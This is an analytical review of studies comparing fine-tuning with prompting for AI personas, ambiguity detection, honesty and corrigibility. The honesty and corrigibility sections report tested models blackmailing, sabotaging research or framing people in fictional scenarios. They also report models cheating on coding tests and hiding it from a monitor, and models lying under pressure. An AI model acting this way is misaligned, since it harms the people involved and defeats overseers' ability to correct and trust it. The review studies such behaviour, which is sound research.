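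The appendix shows that little work went into the prompted arm. The team reused the system prompt it had written for GLM 4.5 Air. This prompt names the assistant, lists the constitution, describes the traits as the basis of the assistant's identity and tells it not to reveal them. The prompt does not say what the assistant should do if a user asks it to drop the character, and the team does not report tuning it for the small models. By contrast, the team revised the constitutions after testing early trained models and adjusted the steering strength by hand for each parent model.

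A one-sentence instruction to stay in character when asked to stop might have changed the result. In *FIGS*, rules for holding a position under pressure prevented most of the failures in much larger models. The effect would probably be smaller here, because Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three parent models, often broke the rules in its system prompt in Mu and colleagues' tests.

The eight instructions also have different meanings in different arms of the experiment. A model trained to be sarcastic can answer "as it normally would" and remain sarcastic, because sarcasm is now its normal manner. A prompted model could reasonably interpret the same words as a request to ignore its system prompt. This difference is partly intentional, because Maiya and colleagues wanted to know whether training had changed the model's default behaviour.

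A model that stays sarcastic when asked for a neutral tone, however, is refusing a reasonable request. The average over all eight instructions counts this refusal as a success. Separate scores for the two kinds of instruction would show how much of the narrow models' lead comes from a changed default and how much from ignoring the user. The test also needs cases where the model should drop the persona, such as when a user in distress asks a sarcastic assistant to be serious.

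Another test has no prompted arm. The untrained parent writes an ordinary first reply, the user says "Tell me more", and a narrow model writes the second reply. F1 rose from 0.79 with DPO alone to 0.95 with the full training on Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 on Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 on Gemma. These figures show the value of the second training stage. A prompted arm would have been easy to add by giving the parent the system prompt and its own plain reply.

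The team also asked GLM 4.5 Air which of two in-character answers was more coherent. The table shows how often it chose the fully trained model's answer.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The result for prompting on Gemma has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is compatible with no difference. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma, when prompted, exaggerated the personas less than the other two parent models did. If Llama and Qwen lost most of their comparisons because they overacted, asking them for more restraint might have reversed many of those losses. The prompt's claim that the models had a "deep desire" to express their traits may have encouraged the overacting.

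The high win rates on Llama and Qwen may also be inflated. The judge had written the answers that the narrow models learned to imitate, so it may have favored their style. The team also discarded every pair on which the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and those were probably the closest pairs. For example, if the team had discarded 200 of 500 pairs and the trained model had won 268 of the other 300, the reported win rate would be 89%. Counting each discarded pair as a tie, worth half a win, would lower it to 74%.

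The team tested three of the personas on five standard benchmarks to look for side effects and concluded that only the malicious one caused notable losses. On Qwen, however, the two benign personas also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 54.7% to below 48%, a drop of about four standard errors. They raised the score on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning, from 59.5% to about 70%. The team did not run these benchmarks on any prompted model, so a persona prompt might have caused similar changes.

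Open Character Training therefore supports the same-model claim for small models when the prompted baseline uses one untuned prompt and the pressure lasts a single message. It offers no evidence for the best-available claim, because the comparison did not include a larger prompted model. The obvious candidate was GLM 4.5 Air with its system prompt, whose behaviour the narrow models copied.

The choice of parent model may matter especially for personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, respond less to persona prompts than models trained by supervised fine-tuning or on another model's outputs. A prompted persona could therefore look weak, even with a good prompt, because of how the developer trained the parent model.

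### One prompt for seven models

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) did include a frontier model. The task was to decide whether a user's last question was ambiguous and, if so, ask a clarifying question. For example, a user who has just heard about two credit cards might ask about the rewards of "this credit card". Other questions only look ambiguous. If a user has mentioned working in the Northeast division, a question about "this division" needs no clarification.

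The team fine-tuned three open models with LoRA on 3,509 labelled examples. Seven prompted models, including the same three without fine-tuning, all received the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model classified correctly.

| Model | Method | Ambiguous (104) | Clear (200) | Clear but looks ambiguous (79) | All (383) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B | Fine-tuned | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
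| Granite-4.0-micro | Fine-tuned | 84.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fine-tuned | 76.9 | 98.5 | 86.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted | 80.8 | 83.0 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | Prompted | 78.8 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompted | 90.4 | 72.5 | 58.2 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 73.1 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | Prompted | 26.9 | 88.0 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
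| Granite-4.0-micro | Prompted | 25.0 | 85.0 | 63.3 | 64.2 |

Training raised the score of Granite-4.1-3B by nearly 32 points and that of GPT-OSS-20B by nearly 16. The best narrow model beat the best prompted one by 17 points, far more than chance could explain on 383 questions. No prompted model reached 80%, so the test left plenty of room for higher scores.

The ranking of the prompted models depends on the mix of clear and ambiguous questions. A program that called every question clear would score 72.8%, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol found 97 of the 104 ambiguous questions, two more than the best narrow model, but it scored badly because it also asked for clarification on 96 of the 279 clear ones. If the ambiguous and clear groups counted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 79% and GPT-4o 70%, reversing their order. The best narrow model would still lead with 95%.

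The shared prompt describes the task, forbids invented details and gives formats for the clarifying question. It instructs the model to treat a question as clear if it has a clear interpretation, but does not explain how clear questions are distinguished from ambiguous ones in the dataset. For instance, the one-word question "Price?" is labeled clear after a discussion of several products, because it asks about all of them. The prompt contains no worked examples, and He and colleagues report no tuning. The narrow models were trained on 742 examples of clear questions that look ambiguous.

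A tuned prompt could state these rules and show some of the examples. If it halved GPT-5.6 Sol's 96 unnecessary questions and caused no other errors, the model's score would rise from 73.1% to 85.6%. To match the best narrow model, it would have to remove 90 of them. An earlier study cited by He and colleagues found that worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly with ambiguous questions, so those two techniques alone seem unlikely to produce a gain that large. Automatic prompt search might do better, since similar contrasting cases helped Yuan and Qian's search.

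He and colleagues also trained Granite-4.0-micro without the misleading clear questions. Its accuracy on such questions fell from 87.3% to 35.4%, below the 63.3% that the same model reached with a prompt alone. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, it now asked for clarification too often. Its overall score fell from 92.4% to 84.6%, which cut its lead over the best prompted model from 13 points to 5. Much of the original lead therefore came from information that the prompted models never received.

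Some of that information may be specific to this dataset. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 test questions and disagreed on four, all among the 20 that looked ambiguous but were clear. They agreed on 80% of the hardest questions, whereas the best narrow model matched the dataset's labels on 96.2%. Twenty questions are a small sample, but the gap suggests that the narrow model learned the dataset's labelling conventions as well as how to recognise ambiguity.

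The way the team built the questions could also have helped the trained models. In the part of the test with retrieved documents, annotators wrote ambiguous questions from lists of subjects, and a program added each one to an existing conversation. About a quarter were added to conversations on a different subject. The clear questions came from the original conversations. A model trained on thousands of such examples could learn to spot an added question, and the best narrow model did classify all 196 cases in this part correctly. The best prompted model scored 82.1%.

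He and colleagues tested one of the smaller narrow models on two new subjects, banking and telecommunications. It scored 92.6% and 90.2%, while the best prompted models scored 70.4% and 71.9%. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new subjects, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the team made most of the new questions the same way as the old ones.

When the models did ask a clarifying question, the difference between training and prompting was smaller. On the ambiguous questions that each model recognised, about 93% of the options that GPT-5.6 Sol and the best narrow model each named were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 73% of the options in the reference answers, compared with 86% for the narrow model. Granite-4.1-30B covered 87% with the shared prompt, so a general model without a tuned prompt could match the narrow models on this measure.

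The study strongly supports the same-model claim for an ordinary, carefully written prompt. It supports the best-available claim only for that prompt and among the seven models tested. Nobody in these conversations tries to talk the model out of its decision, so the study provides no evidence about how the model responds to pressure.

### Where prompting won

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. The methods included prompting, several forms of fine-tuning and activation steering. A judge model scored how clearly the concept appeared, whether the answer still followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. Prompting did best overall, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, was not competitive.

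In AxBench, another language model wrote the prompt for each concept, which gave the prompted model some help. The trained methods learned from a small set of examples for each concept, far less data than the 14 million tokens in Open Character Training. No user asked the model to stop mentioning the concept. The two studies are therefore compatible. Prompting may be the better way to produce a style unless a user objects to it, in which case training may be the better way to keep it.

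*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced Medprompt, a prompting method. For each exam question, Medprompt finds similar training questions and shows them to GPT-4 with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. GPT-4 then answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5%.

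Med-PaLM 2 was fine-tuned from a different model than GPT-4, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning or prompting works better on the same model. It did refute the claim that the specialised model was the best available at the time, though Medprompt, the method used to prompt GPT-4, needed thousands of labelled training questions and several runs per answer.

In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori, Usuyama and colleagues found that o1-preview, a reasoning model, outperformed GPT-4 with the elaborate Medprompt prompt, even with only a simple prompt of its own. Adding worked examples made o1-preview perform worse. A prompt that works very well for one general model can therefore make its successor perform worse.

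Studies comparing prompting with fine-tuning on the same model have favored different methods. Prompts optimized with GEPA beat reinforcement learning on average in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, but in *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning recovered hidden programming ability where prompting failed.

### Honesty: prompts inside the training data

Comparisons of honesty-trained models with prompted frontier models seem rare. Much of the published work instead uses prompts to produce answers for training a model.

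Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one such method at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of runs. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model had behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

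The team then generated new training answers with an extra paragraph in the system prompt describing an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to people. They removed the paragraph before training, so the model learned to give such answers without it. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to answers that explained the ethical reasons for the choice.

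These experiments compare trained models with one another. Adding a prompted model would only require testing the original Claude Sonnet 4 with the same paragraph in its system prompt. If it also misbehaved in about 3% of runs, training would have removed the need for a longer prompt but added little else on this test. A much higher rate would support the same-model claim. However, the system prompt in these situations already gives the model a strong goal, so the paragraph would have to compete with that goal.

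The arms would also need to be tested on situations unlike the training data. Training on situations close to the test lowered the measured rate but did little to improve behaviour in a broader assessment. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, lowered the rate as much and gave better results in the broader assessment.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a similar method for training a model to stick to its own beliefs when a request pushes it to lie. The model first answers with a prompt that encourages honesty, and is then trained to give those answers under pressure. According to the proposal, an honesty system prompt alone improved results by 8.8 to 12.2 points on MASK, a benchmark for this kind of lying. That gain is large enough to make the prompt alone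 an obvious baseline for the training.

Prompting can also add to honesty training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) prompted models already fine-tuned for honesty to answer through a specially marked honest channel. The best average AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation of two classes) rose from 0.864 to 0.884, still very slightly below the paper's own method. On one test that put the models under pressure about harm, the prompted models outscored that method, 0.835 to 0.814.

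The paper's main chart leaves out this prompt, which earlier work had found to be the strongest, and uses standard prompts without further tuning. The chart shows a larger advantage for the new method than the complete results support.

Some studies instead leave out the fine-tuned model. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares an honest system prompt with steering and with direct changes to a model's weights, but excludes fine-tuning because it needs labelled replies and much more computation. Its scoring method would suit a comparison with a fine-tuned model well. The method uses plain questions to establish what the unedited model believes, drops the questions the model gets wrong, and then counts how often the model still gives the true answer when told to lie.

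Gains from honesty training can also come from something other than its focus on honesty. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Chinese Qwen3 models to be more honest and used Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, as a control. The control models also scored high on honesty, but the improvement nearly disappeared when they were trained on Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek, another Chinese model. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have taught the models values that differ from those of their Chinese developers.

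Prompting can likewise do poorly because of the choice of parent model. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) tried to restore the willingness to admit ignorance in models that had lost it when fine-tuned for other tasks. Worked examples in the prompt did badly, and the paper suggests that the earlier fine-tuning had weakened the models' ability to learn from such examples. The same prompt might have worked much better on a parent without that fine-tuning.

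### Corrigibility: a proposal without results

A corrigible model lets the people in charge of it correct it, change its goals or shut it down. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training models to have this as their only overriding goal. Its research plan includes comparing ways to give a model knowledge of the person it serves, such as a system prompt, weights fine-tuned with LoRA, a soft prompt, an external memory and the conversation itself. The comparison would measure each option's accuracy, stability, ease of updating and resistance to manipulation.

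As of October 2026, no published study seems to have compared prompts with fine-tuned weights as places for a corrigible model to store facts about its principal. Such a study would also answer a different question from the one in the running example. A prompt would probably be easy to update, since anyone can edit it in seconds, but fine-tuned weights might better resist a user who claims to be the principal.

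The appendix to Potham and Harms's proposal contains most of a strong prompted baseline. It defines corrigibility under an invented name, to avoid the word's existing associations, then gives dozens of short cases with verdicts, as well as a quiz. They suggest using this text to generate training data. Researchers could also put the text in a frontier model's system prompt, then test whether this model and one trained on the generated data obey orders to shut down as the reasons to disobey get stronger.

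There is some evidence that prompting can reduce incorrigible behaviour. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) asked Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo to write code that passes a series of tests, while another model monitored them for cheating and attempts to hide it. When the prompt gave the models a version of the goal rewritten to make them accept correction, they showed far less incorrigible behaviour than with the original goal. This language-model experiment relied on prompts, so it cannot show whether training would have worked better or lasted longer.

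### Keeping a behaviour through further training

Prompted behaviours seem to survive further training less well than trained ones. In experiments with model organisms, training on harmless, unrelated data easily removed unwanted traits that came from a fixed system prompt, with little loss of general ability, probably because the models learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. Traits trained into the weights generally lasted longer, especially when the training had adjusted all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter, although many of these also faded. This gives companies that often update their models another reason to prefer training, but it doesn't matter if the weights never change.

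### The claims each study supports

| Study | Trained and prompted arms | Prompt tuning | Pressure | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Both, in three small parents | None reported | One added instruction | Same-model claim, for one untuned prompt |
| He and colleagues | Both, including a frontier model | None reported | None | Same-model claim; best-available claim only among the models tested, with one shared prompt |
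| *AxBench* | Both, in two Gemma 2 models | A language model wrote each prompt | None | Prompting beats light training in the same model |
| Medprompt | Both, with different parents | Extensive | None | A prompted general model was better than the leading specialised one in 2023 |
| *From Medprompt to o1* | General models only | Several strategies tested | None | Prompts need retuning for new models |
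| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Honesty-trained models with and without a prompt | Existing prompt, with small variations | Some tests | A prompt can add to training |
| *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* | Prompted, steered and edited models | Not the focus | Instructions to lie | No claim about fine-tuning |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Trained models | Prompts only generate training data | Strong goals and chances to misbehave | Better training data helps; no claim against prompting |
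| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Prompted models in the language-model test | Goal rewritten by a fixed method | A coding task that invites cheating | Prompting can reduce incorrigible behaviour |
| Potham and Harms | Both proposed | Not yet run | Proposed | No claim yet |
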